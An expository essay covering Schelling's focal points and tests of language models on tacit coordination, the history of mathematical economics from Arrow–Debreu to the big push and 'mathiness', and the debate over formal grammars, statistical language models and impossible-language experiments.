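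Schelling's evidence on this point was weaker than he suggested. In his version, matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails reversed the amounts. Heads was chosen by 16 of 22 players on one side and 15 of 22 on the other, which he considered substantially better than chance. But at those rates, a random pair would match only 58 per cent of the time. Raising the stakes doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015) found that larger prizes improved coordination when the two players' payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal.

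### Theories of what stands out

A focal point is easy to define formally. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an equilibrium e with the highest salience, S(e). This definition is exact, but the difficult part is specifying S, which the paper describes as unknown and highly dependent on context. If two players have different versions of S, they may have no focal point in common.

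In the 1990s the economist Michael Bacharach proposed that people choose between options *as they describe them*, and that some descriptions occur to more people than others. Suppose two players must choose the same cup from two red ones and four white ones, and one white cup has a hairline crack. Everyone notices the colours, but each player notices the crack only with probability v. Players who don't notice it choose a red cup at random. If all players who notice the crack choose the cracked cup, each of them succeeds with probability v. If they all choose a red cup at random instead, each succeeds half the time. So they should choose the cracked cup only if v is above one half. This result shows when to use an obscure clue, but it requires a list of the features people might notice and the probability that they notice each one.

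Bacharach and Robert Sugden, one of the economists who ran the 1994 experiments, also developed the idea of *team reasoning*. Players ask which rule would work best if both followed it, instead of asking what their partner will do. "Choose the one that isn't a capital" is a good rule for the Dutch list. But it works only if both players sort the cities into capitals and others, and not, say, into those they have and haven't visited.

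A third approach, *level-k* reasoning, starts with imaginary level-0 players who choose what stands out to them. Level-1 players choose the best response to level 0, level-2 players choose the best response to level 1, and so on. Crawford and colleagues used this to explain the X–Y results. Suppose level-0 players choose the option that pays them more 52 per cent of the time. A level-1 player 1 then expects player 2 to choose X with probability 0.52. With a ten-cent difference, X is worth 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 to player 1 and Y is worth 0.48 × $5.10 ≈ $2.45, so player 1 chooses X. With a one-dollar difference, Y is worth 0.48 × $6 = $2.88, so player 1 chooses Y. The theory accounts for the reversal, but only with a suitable level-0 probability, which researchers estimate from the choices they want to explain.

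Such estimates can be doubtful. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, applied level-k reasoning to experiments in which one player hid a prize in one of four boxes, marked A, B, A, A, and another player opened one. In equilibrium, both players choose each box with 25 per cent probability, but 37 per cent of hiders and 46 per cent of seekers chose the third box. The model fits well if the end boxes stand out more than the one marked B, which Crawford and Iriberri found surprising. Stefan Penczynski later recorded players' discussions of the same game and concluded that B stood out far more. Wolff (2017) ran six experiments to measure salience in such games and concluded that nobody can assume in advance what participants will find salient.

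So salience in these theories, like fitness in Haldane's equation, is a quantity that someone has to measure. Given that measurement, the theories can explain some behavior. Crawford and Iriberri estimated a mixture of reasoning levels from the hiding game and used it to explain people's first moves in a different card game, but they had to decide again which cards stood out.

### Why Schelling thought nobody could deduce it

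Schelling had expected this. He argued that in a game of pure conflict, each player can work out a strategy alone and has every reason to avoid giving anything away, whereas players who need to coordinate must reach a shared understanding. An analyst who knows what one rational person wants can deduce what that person will do, but can't deduce what two people will recognize in each other's hints. We can't find out whether two people can see the same picture in an ink blot, when each knows the other is trying to, without asking two people. He compared settling such questions by deduction to proving "that a particular joke is bound to be funny".

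Schelling applied this point to advice as well as prediction. If people can coordinate better than they would by following a formal theory, a rational player should ignore the theory's recommendation. John Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless spent years looking for a rule that would select a single equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone, and they published one in 1988. Schelling had already answered that any such theory would be self-enforcing once everyone accepted it. The theory itself would then be the focal point, like a sign in a department store telling lost couples to meet at the information booth.

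The Paris–Dijon example proves part of Schelling's claim, since no rule based only on payoffs can choose Paris. A theory of perception and culture might still predict what people find salient, but Schelling argues that game theorists can't get such a theory by thinking harder about rationality, and later experiments support him.

### Language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so their answers might reflect what people find salient. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on 28 questions that Bardsley's group had given to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked each question 90 times, using three random orders of the answers, and measured how often two randomly chosen answers matched.

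The models agreed with one another more than people did when asked only to pick an answer. When asked to match a partner, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Nobody had asked the models to coordinate in the picking task, so they agreed because their answers varied less, and agreement was higher still among models from the same family. Success at matching a partner therefore doesn't by itself show that the models were modelling each other, since two copies of a program can match perfectly without doing so.

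More reasoning didn't help. When OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B reasoned more, it often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, which was useless because the order was random. Asking the models to choose what was most salient to humans also made little difference. But asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above on both sets.

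The paper also uses a bargaining game in which two players divide disks on a board and both lose money on any disk they disagree about. It combines the models' choices with moves that people made in an earlier study. The people's average payoff was 18.8 with the smaller GPT-oss-20B as their partner and 32.0 with GPT-oss-120B. The models' own payoff was about 28.5 in both cases, so nearly all the benefit of the larger model went to its human partners.

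Another comparison of language models, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), uses a game much like Schelling's unequal version of heads or tails. Matching on A gives one player 10 and the other 7, and matching on B reverses this. The researchers also run the game with the payoffs swapped, to control for "label bias". That is sensible for measuring how models respond to payoffs, but a preference for the label A is only a bias if the other player doesn't share it, because a shared preference lets the players coordinate.

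Aharon and colleagues caution that their human answers come from particular groups of people at a particular time. The cultural prompt brought the models' answers closer to those groups' answers, but it would need to be tested again before being relied on with other people.

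## What economics gained and lost from mathematics

Schelling published his book while most economic theorists were switching from prose to mathematics. In 1940, less than 3 per cent of the refereed pages of the *American Economic Review* contained any mathematics, and it was rudimentary. In 1990 nearly 40 per cent did, and it was more advanced. These figures come from Gerard Debreu's presidential address to the American Economic Association (Debreu 1991). Debreu had done as much as anyone to bring about the change. Using mathematics, economists discovered things about market equilibrium that they had missed in two centuries of writing prose. But in the same period they neglected a sensible idea about poor countries for about thirty years, apparently because nobody could put it into equations.

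### Equilibrium in words

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that people who each pursue their own interest in a market can serve the common good without meaning to. The usual explanation relies on prices. If bakers bring more bread to market than customers want to buy, the price falls, so some bakers bake less and some customers buy more. A shortage has the opposite effect. A market is in *equilibrium* when the price leaves neither a surplus nor a shortage. People could use this theory without equations to explain why a bad harvest makes bread expensive and why a cap on rents makes flats hard to find.

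Alfred Marshall, the most influential economist in Britain until the 1930s, was an able mathematician who worked out many of his ideas in equations, then left the equations out of his books or put them in appendices. In a 1906 letter to the statistician Arthur Bowley, reproduced in *Alfred Marshall on Mathematics in Economics*, he explained his rules for using mathematics. He used it as shorthand, translated the result into English, looked for examples that mattered in real life, and then burned the mathematics. If he couldn't find any examples, he burned the English too, which he said he did often.

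Marshall's rules protect well against empty theorems, but no example could settle whether there is a set of prices at which *every* market is in equilibrium at once, a question the French economist Léon Walras had raised in the 1870s. The price of bread affects the demand for cheese, which affects the wages of dairy workers, which affect the demand for bread. Walras noted that his model had as many equations as unknowns, but as Debreu remarks in *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode* (1983), this can't convince a mathematician. The equation x² = −1, for example, has one unknown but no real solution.

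### The existence proof

Abraham Wald proved in the 1930s that an equilibrium exists in special cases, but hardly anyone noticed. The best-known general proof is Arrow and Debreu's *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1954). It defines an equilibrium as a list of prices, with a plan for every firm and consumer, such that each firm makes as much profit as it can at those prices, each consumer buys the best combination of goods they can afford, no good is in short supply, and any surplus good is free.

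Their main assumptions were:

- Firms and consumers treat prices as given, because each is too small to affect them.
- Firms have no increasing returns to scale. If a firm can carry out a plan, it can also make half the output with half the inputs.
- Consumers always want more of something. Their preferences have no sudden jumps, and if they prefer one basket of goods to another, they also prefer any mixture of the two to the worse one.
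- Everyone starts with some of every good to sell. Arrow and Debreu called this "clearly unrealistic", and in a second theorem they assumed instead that everyone can do some kind of useful work.

They proved that under these assumptions at least one equilibrium exists.

The idea is easiest to see with two goods, bread and cheese. If bread is almost free, people want more than there is, and if it is extremely expensive compared with cheese, there is a surplus. If the shortage changes smoothly as the price rises, it must be zero at some price in between. To handle many goods, Arrow and Debreu added an imaginary price-setter who raises the prices of goods that are in short supply. A theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani then guarantees a combination of prices and plans that nobody, including the price-setter, has a reason to change.

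Increasing returns can break this argument. Suppose an oven costs $50 to heat and holds 100 loaves, and the ingredients cost 50 cents a loaf. At a price of $1, the baker breaks even on a full oven and loses money on anything less. The baker therefore bakes nothing below $1 and 100 loaves above it. If customers want 60, no price makes supply equal demand. With a thousand ovens and customers who want 60,000 loaves, the problem disappears, since 600 bakers can fill their ovens while 400 stay idle. So increasing returns threaten equilibrium mainly when a producer must be large compared with its market to be efficient, which is hard to discover by reasoning about supply and demand in prose.

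Kenneth Arrow had also proved a version of Smith's claim, that in equilibrium no redistribution of the goods can make everybody better off. If one did, each person's new basket would have to cost more than they could afford, or they would have bought it already. The new baskets together would then cost more than the old ones, which is impossible because they contain the same goods at the same prices.

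Debreu's claim that this kind of theorem expresses Smith's principle precisely seems too strong. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can still be in equilibrium, and the theorem still holds because any redistribution would make the owner worse off. Few people would call that the common good, so fairness is part of what the formalization leaves out.

Exact definitions also let economists reuse their theorems. In 1953 Arrow suggested treating an umbrella delivered if it rains as a different good from one delivered if it doesn't. Nothing in the theorems depends on what the goods are, so economists had a theory of markets under uncertainty, including insurance, without proving anything again.

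### What rational consumers can do to a market

Arrow and Debreu did not investigate whether an economy has only one equilibrium, or whether prices move towards it. Both seem to follow from common sense if people always buy less of what becomes more expensive, but people who sell bread may eat more of it when its price rises, because the higher price makes them richer.

Suppose a baker has 140 loaves and always eats three loaves with each cheese, while a dairy farmer has 140 cheeses and always eats three cheeses with each loaf. We can imagine thousands of such bakers and farmers, so that nobody can influence the price. Given the price of a loaf in cheeses, we can work out what each person wants to consume.

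| Price of a loaf | Baker wants | Dairy farmer wants | Total demand for bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ cheese | 84 loaves, 28 cheeses | 40 loaves, 120 cheeses | 124 (surplus of 16) |
| 1 cheese | 105 loaves, 35 cheeses | 35 loaves, 105 cheeses | 140 (equilibrium) |
| 2 cheeses | 120 loaves, 40 cheeses | 28 loaves, 84 cheeses | 148 (shortage of 8) |

Doubling the price of bread creates a *shortage* of bread, because the baker is now richer and keeps more of it. The shortage pushes the price up further. If the price falls below one cheese, the resulting surplus pushes it down further. Both people behave sensibly, but the ordinary law of supply and demand drives the market away from equilibrium.

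In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein asked how strange such markets can be. Under standard assumptions, total demand always changes smoothly with prices, and the shortages and surpluses cancel out in value because people spend exactly what they earn. (At a price of two cheeses per loaf, the shortage of 8 loaves is worth 16 cheeses, and there is a surplus of 16 cheeses.) Sonnenschein conjectured that these two conditions are the only restrictions. Rolf Mantel and Debreu proved him right in 1974. For almost any pattern of shortages and surpluses that satisfies both conditions, some group of perfectly rational consumers would produce it. In Debreu's words, the assumption that people maximize their satisfaction puts "essentially no restriction" on total demand.

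Economists had often argued from rational individuals to well-behaved markets without noticing that the argument needed another premise. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that a stronger assumption about individual rationality is not enough, so the premise has to be about who owns what and how people's tastes differ. Debreu reports that theorists began to study both. The theorem does not show that real markets behave strangely, since the consumers it requires may be nothing like real ones. But an economist who says that competition will bring prices to equilibrium is making a claim about a particular population and needs evidence about it.

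### An idea without a model

Increasing returns, which Arrow and Debreu had to exclude, were central to a theory about why some countries stay poor. In *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, Rosenstein-Rodan (1943) imagined moving 20,000 unemployed workers from the land into a large new shoe factory. The workers would earn more than before but spend only a little of their wages on shoes, so the factory would probably fail. If many industries opened factories at once, which economists call a *big push*, their workers could buy one another's products and all the factories might succeed.

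Albert Hirschman, in *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958), agreed that industries depend on one another but thought governments should start with a few key ones. He called the connections between industries *linkages*. A steelworks has a backward linkage to coal mining, for example, if its demand for coal makes it worthwhile to open a mine of efficient size.

According to Krugman, in *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, these ideas were influential for about fifteen years and then vanished from economics, although nobody had refuted them. By the time he was a student in the 1970s, they seemed "not so much wrong as meaningless". He thinks they vanished because economists couldn't model them. A factory big enough to need a big push is also big enough to affect prices, and until the mid-1970s economists could model whole economies only if every firm took prices as given. Krugman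 imagines a referee reading Rosenstein-Rodan's paper after 1960 and asking why nobody would build a smaller factory. If the answer was economies of scale, the referee would object that this means imperfect competition, which nobody could model, and conclude that the paper made no sense.

Krugman compares this to the history of European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century maps showed the interior full of cities and rivers, some real, along with men whose mouths were in their stomachs. As standards rose, mapmakers stopped accepting second-hand reports. By the eighteenth century, maps showed the coastline accurately but left the interior nearly empty, omitting real places such as Timbuktu as well as the imaginary men.

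Krugman's best evidence is the fate of a rival theory. Arthur Lewis assumed that poor countries have plenty of surplus labour. Krugman thinks the evidence for this was weak, but Lewis left out economies of scale, so theorists could model his idea, and they wrote many papers about it. Hirschman instead blamed the decline on attacks from both orthodox and Marxist economists, and on the political disasters in many developing countries. Both accounts may be partly right, since a theory without a model would have been harder to defend against such attacks.

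### A big push in numbers

*Industrialization and the Big Push* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) revived the idea. Krugman gives a simplified version of the model, which a few numbers can illustrate.

Suppose a country has many industries with 100 workers each, and people divide their spending equally among the industries' products. With traditional methods, a worker makes one unit and earns 1 by selling it. In each industry, one firm could open a factory, which needs 20 workers before it can make anything, plus half a worker for each unit. The firm has to pay a wage of 1.5 to attract workers, and it can't charge more than 1 per unit because traditional producers would undercut it.

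| | One factory alone | A factory in every industry |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold per factory | 100 | 160 |
| Workers per factory | 70 | 100 |
| Wages paid | 105 | 150 |
| Profit | −5 | 10 |

A lone factory sells 100 units, because that is all people can afford to buy, and it loses 5. If every industry has a factory, each factory uses 20 workers for overheads and 80 to make 160 units. Wages and profits add up to 160 per industry, which is enough to buy what the factories make. So there are two equilibria, one with no factories and one with factories everywhere. A factory breaks even when it sells 120 units, which happens when half of the industries have modernized. Below that point owners want to close their factories, and above it others want to open them.

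Writing down the model showed that Rosenstein-Rodan's argument needs more than he had made explicit. One might think that the factories help one another by earning profits, which their owners then spend. Murphy and colleagues proved that this is not enough. Suppose factory workers earn only the traditional wage of 1, but a factory needs 60 workers for overheads. A lone factory loses 10. If every industry has one, each makes only 80 units and loses 20, so a big push makes things worse. A factory that loses money has to help the others in some other way. In the first example it does so through wages. The lone factory's 70 workers earn 35 more than before, so total income rises by 30 even though the owner loses 5. (Murphy and colleagues found two other ways, one of which is to share the cost of a railway.)

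Even with higher wages, the result depends on how much higher they are. In this example, if factories have to pay a premium of less than about 43 per cent over the traditional wage, the country industrializes without a push. If the premium is more than 60 per cent, a push fails. Krugman says that the big push sounds like something that must be true when it is described in words, but the model shows only that it *might* be.

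The benefit may also be smaller than it looks. Murphy and colleagues assumed that factories pay more because people dislike working in them. On that assumption, 50 of the 60 extra units per industry only compensate workers for unpleasant jobs, which leaves a real gain of 10.

The first example also assumes that factories sell only at home. If they could export freely, a lone shoe factory would have plenty of customers. Murphy and colleagues therefore looked at evidence on fast-growing economies from the early 1950s to the early 1970s. In those with more than 20 million people, home demand accounted for 72 to 74 per cent of the growth in industrial output. Even in South Korea, famous for its exports, it accounted for 53 per cent. These figures suggest that home markets mattered, but they don't show that any country was stuck in the worse equilibrium.

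### Questions that economists don't ask

The big push may be one case of a general problem. Akerlof (2020), in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Journals and universities reward "hard" research over "soft" research.
2. Economists choose their topics with these rewards in mind.
3. Some important topics are difficult to study in a hard way.
4. Therefore economists neglect important topics.

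In 1991 Debreu, himself a mathematical economist, confirmed much of the argument about rewards. He said that referees and promotion committees judge by their own values, and that an economist who expects them to admire mathematical sophistication will try to display it. In thirteen leading American departments, the share of professors who were Fellows of the Econometric Society, the main association of mathematical economists, had risen from less than 1 per cent to nearly half in fifty years. Debreu thought that a theorist's mathematical background influenced even which questions the theorist chose to study.

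It is harder to show that the neglected topics are important, because nobody has studied them properly. The big push is a convincing example only because someone eventually modelled it. Krugman advises economists to look out for good ideas that nobody has formalized, but admits he can't think of any. Perhaps there are few, but someone who has spent a career building models may also be badly placed to recognize them. Noy and Noy suggest one candidate, research on the very long-term future, which they think economists avoid for the reason Akerlof gives. Akerlof proposes that journals and promotion committees tolerate more kinds of research, which doesn't require anyone to agree on which topics are neglected.

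### Mathiness

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), Paul Romer used the word "mathiness" for writing that looks like mathematical theory but leaves the connections between words, symbols and evidence loose. Romer says that "capital" in Robert Solow's theory of growth corresponds both to a variable in the equations and to machines and buildings that people can count. He contrasts this with a 2010 paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott that includes an input called "location", which has no unit and which nobody can observe. They assumed that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population, and Romer asks whether an extra 70-year-old retiree adds as much of it as an extra 5-year-old.

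Romer's most technical example concerns Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll. They analysed an economy that keeps growing because of a questionable assumption about what people know at the start, and said that a more plausible economy, in which new knowledge arrives extremely rarely, is "observationally equivalent". Romer points out that if new knowledge arrives rarely enough, growth in the second economy is close to zero at any date when someone could measure it. The two growth rates agree only in the infinitely distant future, which nobody can observe.

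Romer fears that mathiness will spread, and he borrows Akerlof's argument about used cars, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay enough for the good ones. Readers can't easily tell mathiness from careful theory. If it wastes their time too often, they will stop checking the mathematics in any paper, and then authors will have no reason to do careful work. His evidence that this has already happened is thin, just a few papers, mostly by economists on the other side of a dispute he has been part of for decades. But his distinction is useful even if mathiness is rare, because a computer could check every line of a proof about "location" without revealing that the word refers to nothing.

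Romer wants economists who use mathematics to say exactly what their symbols refer to. In *Mathiness and Academic Identity*, he says people wrongly believe he wants less mathematics. Akerlof wants economists to accept more work without hard methods, and economists could do what both of them ask.

### The case for models

Paul Samuelson thought that most economic ideas were already mathematical. Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics* quotes his view that putting them into prose takes "mental gymnastics of a peculiarly depraved type". Dani Rodrik's defence is more modest: economists use mathematics "not because they are smart, but because they are not smart enough" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Some Thoughts About Economic Exposition in Math and Words*, 2018). People who reason in words can easily rely on an assumption without noticing it. Krugman adds that everyone has to simplify, so those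 who reject models use metaphors instead, which are models with hidden assumptions.

Both concepts in this section support Rodrik and Krugman's claim that mathematics exposes hidden assumptions. Economists needed mathematics to show that rational consumers don't guarantee a stable market, and that the big push argument depends on an assumption such as higher wages.

But Krugman's claim that ideas don't last unless someone puts them into a model is less convincing. Schelling's focal points have lasted since 1960, although no model yet predicts them without separate evidence about what stands out. Economists could have taught the big push in the same way, as a plausible argument with a gap in it. Krugman notes that the eventual model takes three pages and could, it seems, have been written in 1955. He concludes that progress may require a temporary loss of knowledge, but the mapmakers could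 have drawn the Niger with a dotted line to show that its course was uncertain.

### More data, less theory

Debreu said in 1991 that economic theory had to insist on logical consistency because, unlike physics, it had no secure base of experiments. Since then economists have relied much more on data and experiments, and pure theory now fills a smaller share of their leading journals.

This trend probably helps with Romer's problem, since people who have to measure a quantity must decide what it is. It helps less with Akerlof's, because a randomized trial is as "hard" a method as a theorem, and economists who insist on trials will neglect whatever they can't randomize. They can randomize which villages get loans, for example, but not which poor countries open all their factories at once.

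## Grammaticality: formal grammars and statistical language models

Linguists have had two kinds of mathematics for describing sentences since the 1950s, and they disagree about which one explains anything. A *formal grammar* is a set of exact rules that produces some strings of words and no others. A *statistical language model* assigns each word a probability based on the words before it. Both are exact, but nobody has exactly defined what counts as explaining a language.

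### Grammatical, acceptable, meaningful, probable

English speakers can tell that "John ate a sandwich" is a sentence and "Sandwich a ate John" isn't. A string of words is *grammatical* if it follows the rules that speakers of the language follow, whether or not they can state them. For centuries, authors wrote useful grammar books using only this informal concept, giving rules and examples and trusting readers to fill the gaps.

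Linguists can't observe the rules of grammar directly, so they ask speakers which strings sound right. The answers measure *acceptability*, which is not quite the same as grammaticality. "The mouse the cat caught died" sounds fine, but "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught died" sounds terrible, even though it only repeats the same construction (the dog chased the cat, which caught the mouse, which died). Most linguists therefore call the longer string grammatical and attribute how bad it sounds to the limits of human memory.

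A string such as "John eated a sandwich" can also be meaningful without being grammatical. Probability depends on much besides grammar. *Probabilistic Syntax* (Manning, 2003) reports that one of Noam Chomsky's objections to probabilistic models was that New York appears in text more often than Dayton, Ohio, for no linguistic reason.

### Why a fixed number of states is not enough

In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), Chomsky asked what kind of device could produce all the sentences of English and nothing else. Like Carnap, he began with clear cases, such as the two strings about John, and required any grammar to get them right. He then asked whether a given kind of grammar can describe English at all, a question he could answer with a proof. He also asked whether it can do so simply, and whether the description is "revealing", meaning that it helps us understand how people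 use sentences.

The simplest device he considered is a *finite-state* grammar, a machine with a fixed number of states that produces a word each time it moves from one state to another. It can loop, so it can produce infinitely many sentences, but its only memory is its current state.

In one artificial language, the only sentences are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. If a machine with 100 states produces all of them, it must be in the same state just after the last a in at least two of the first 101 sentences, say those with three a's and seven a's. From that state it can go on to produce seven b's, however it got there. So it can also produce three a's followed by seven b's, which isn't in the language. The same argument works for any finite number of states.

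English has nested pairs like these. In "If either it rains or it snows, then the match is off", the pair "either … or" sits inside the pair "if … then". After m opening words, each "if" or "either", the machine has to supply their partners in reverse order. There are 2ᵐ possible sequences of opening words, and the machine needs a different state for each. Twenty levels require more than a million states, and the rules of English set no limit on the number of levels.

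Two rules are enough for the artificial language:

1. Replace Z with ab.
2. Replace Z with aZb.

Starting from Z, we can write Z → aZb → aaZbb → aaabbb. Each use of the second rule adds an a and a matching b, so their numbers stay equal without any counting. Chomsky called this kind of system a *phrase-structure* grammar. In a grammar of English, the symbols like Z stand for phrases. For example, one rule replaces "sentence" with a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.

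One objection to Chomsky's proof that English has no finite-state grammar is that nobody nests clauses twenty levels deep. Chomsky replied that limiting sentence length would make a finite-state grammar possible, since even a list of sentences would count as one, but that it would be too complicated to be of much use. His theorem is therefore about an idealized English, much as Turing's was about a clerk with unlimited paper.

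Phrase-structure rules also did well on Chomsky's third question. The simplest rules give "They are flying planes" two different derivations, one in which "are flying" is the verb and one in which "flying planes" is a noun phrase. The sentence does have two meanings, though nobody wrote the rules to produce them. But Chomsky found such rules clumsy for passives, and proposed adding *transformations*, such as one that turns "The man ate the food" into "The food was eaten by the man". He argued that transformations made the description simpler, but had no proof that phrase-structure grammars couldn't generate English.

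### Colorless green ideas

Chomsky also considered a statistical approach, in which a machine chooses each word according to how often it has followed the previous n words. Shannon had generated English-like text in this way. Chomsky's counterexample was this pair:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

The first is grammatical, though nonsensical, and the second is not. Chomsky assumed that no two neighbouring words in the first had ever occurred together. A model based on past frequencies would then give both strings a probability of zero. He concluded that no such model could distinguish them, however large n was. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), he extended the claim to any statistical model of grammaticality.

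*Formal grammar and information theory* (Pereira, 2000) pointed out that this assumes unseen events have zero probability. Statisticians already had a method for estimating the probability of such events, due to Turing and I. J. Good and published in 1953.

Pereira tested the pair on a model that sorts words into 16 classes. The probability that word y follows word x is

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(y | c),

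where the sum is over the classes c. Suppose that after "green" the model expects a word from a certain class half the time, and "ideas" makes up a thousandth of that class. Then "ideas" has a probability of at least 0.0005 after "green", even if nobody has ever written "green ideas". The classes also make the model much smaller. With 10,000 words there are 100 million possible pairs, but the formula needs only about 320,000 numbers. Nobody tells the model what the classes are, because it works them out from the text.

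After training on newspapers, the model assigned the first string a probability about 200,000 times that of the second. An average factor of about 21 at each of the four pairs of neighbouring words would produce that ratio. The ratio varies a lot with the method. Jon Sprouse and colleagues used sequences of three words and put it at about 38, but they agree that Chomsky's argument fails for these two strings.

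Pereira's test refutes the claim that statistics can't separate the pair, but it doesn't show that being grammatical is the same as being probable. He compared two orderings of the same five words, so differences in length and vocabulary cancelled out. In general, no probability cut-off separates grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so at most a million strings can have a probability above one in a million. If English has infinitely many sentences, any cut-off excludes nearly all of them, while short nonsense strings may pass.

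His model also has a fixed number of states, so it can't handle unlimited nesting. This limit comes from its finite memory, not from its use of probabilities. A formal grammar can also be a statistical model. If we attach probabilities to the two rules above, say ¾ to the first and ¼ to the second, the grammar produces aaabbb with probability ¼ × ¼ × ¾ ≈ 0.05, and strings outside the language with probability zero.

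OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, predicts each *token* (a word or piece of a word) from at most the previous 1,024, so strictly speaking it is one of the frequency machines Chomsky described, with n = 1,024. But there are more than 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ possible sequences of that length, too many to estimate their probabilities by counting. GPT-2 instead computes the probabilities with a neural network, which can treat sequences that were not in its training data like similar ones that were.

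### Do language models refute Chomsky?

In 2011 Chomsky complained that statistical models imitate data without explaining it. Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, answered that nearly all working speech recognition, translation and web search relied on such models, and that language is too irregular for neat rules. His example was the spelling rule "I before E except after C". In a very large sample of English, "cie" was more common than "cei", a fact that a table of letter frequencies captures but does not explain.

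In 2023, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi went further in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. He argued that these models learn grammar from text without any built-in grammatical principles, which many of Chomsky's followers had thought impossible. He also argued that the models are themselves theories of language, and better ones than linguists have produced, because they make precise predictions about any sentence.

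The linguist Roni Katzir replied the same year that language models are poor theories of human language. One of his objections, which he later developed with Danny Fox, is that a model gives each string a single probability and doesn't separate whether the string is correct from how likely it is. The problem with cut-offs shows why this distinction matters. But a model could make the distinction internally, and people who looked only at its probabilities would miss that.

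Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, defend a middle position they first set out in 2025. They think linguistic theory still gives the best account of what speakers know, and that language models don't replace it. But they argue that training a system on strings doesn't limit it to representing facts about strings. Children hear only sounds, yet they learn more than acoustics. Researchers examining or altering models' internal states have found representations of grammatical structure.

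Chomsky and two colleagues made a more testable objection in the *New York Times* in 2023. They wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility" (quoted in Bowers and Mitchell, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, 2025). On Chomsky's view, children are born with a *universal grammar* that restricts which languages they can learn. This would explain why they learn so fast, and also why languages lack certain kinds of rules. For example, no known language places a verb's ending by counting words. A program that learns every language equally easily could not explain either fact.

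### Impossible languages

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the objection. They altered a collection of English text, roughly as much as a child encounters, in about a dozen ways. They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version, five times with different random starting points. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or in a fixed order that depended only on the sentence's length. Others reversed all or part of the sentence. The subtlest version placed a marker for singular or plural four words after the verb, as in "He clean his very messy books S", while the comparison language placed it directly after the verb.

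They measured *perplexity* on 10,000 new sentences. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Unaltered English, or the version closest to it, had the lowest perplexity in every group. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles. The reversed languages were close to English, and the differences for the counting languages were "quite minimal". A closer test of the markers showed that GPT-2 also learned the counting rules, though less well. It used the same method in each case, carrying information about the subject forward to where the marker belonged.

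Bowers and Mitchell reply that results on the hardest languages prove nothing. A random shuffle leaves no word order to learn. Ten different words have about 3.6 million orderings, so shuffling them adds up to 22 bits of randomness per sentence, which no learner could predict. The fixed shuffles amount to a different language for each sentence length. Bowers and Mitchell consider the language models' success with other impossible languages enough to rule out the language models as models of human learning.

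They are right about the random shuffle. The reversed languages are a fairer test. Anyone can undo a reversal, so the reversed text has the same entropy as the original, and any difference in difficulty comes from the learner. But Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on the 2024 experiments, note that it may be too strict to require that a learner learn only possible languages. In a 2003 study, adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

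Tim Hunter raises another objection in his reply, *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones* (2025). A constituent is a phrase that acts as a unit, like "his very messy books". In the comparison language, the marker comes straight after the verb, so a learner can place it without knowing anything about phrases. GPT-2 may have learned this language more easily just because the marker is closer to the verb.

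### Later experiments

Researchers then tested more languages. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on 12 languages from four families and found that it largely, but not perfectly, separated real languages from impossible ones. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, altered nine languages in six ways each and found no such separation. The real language was easier for GPT-2 in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what would be expected by chance.

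That total combines different results for different alterations. When the alteration swapped neighbouring words throughout the sentence, the real language was easier in eight cases out of nine, which would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. When it reversed the whole sentence, the real language was easier in only two. The total also ignores the size of each difference, and many of the learning curves almost coincided. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that they divided text into tokens differently from earlier researchers and used different training settings, which might explain the disagreement. They add, fairly, that a good measure of what is humanly possible shouldn't depend on such choices.

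It does seem to depend on them. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) also compares natural and reversed text, and GPT-2's final prediction error was 0.83 on natural text and 1.81 on reversed text. Each language had only one training run, so we can't tell how much of the difference was luck.

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at larger models. The table gives the increase in perplexity compared with the corresponding unaltered language.

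| Alteration | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Part of sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 1% |

Except with the random shuffle, the differences shrink as models grow, which favours Chomsky's claim that such programs can learn almost anything. But the larger models had learned from enormous amounts of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues trained them on the altered versions. They may have learned to translate the altered sentences back into English, which a child with no first language couldn't do.

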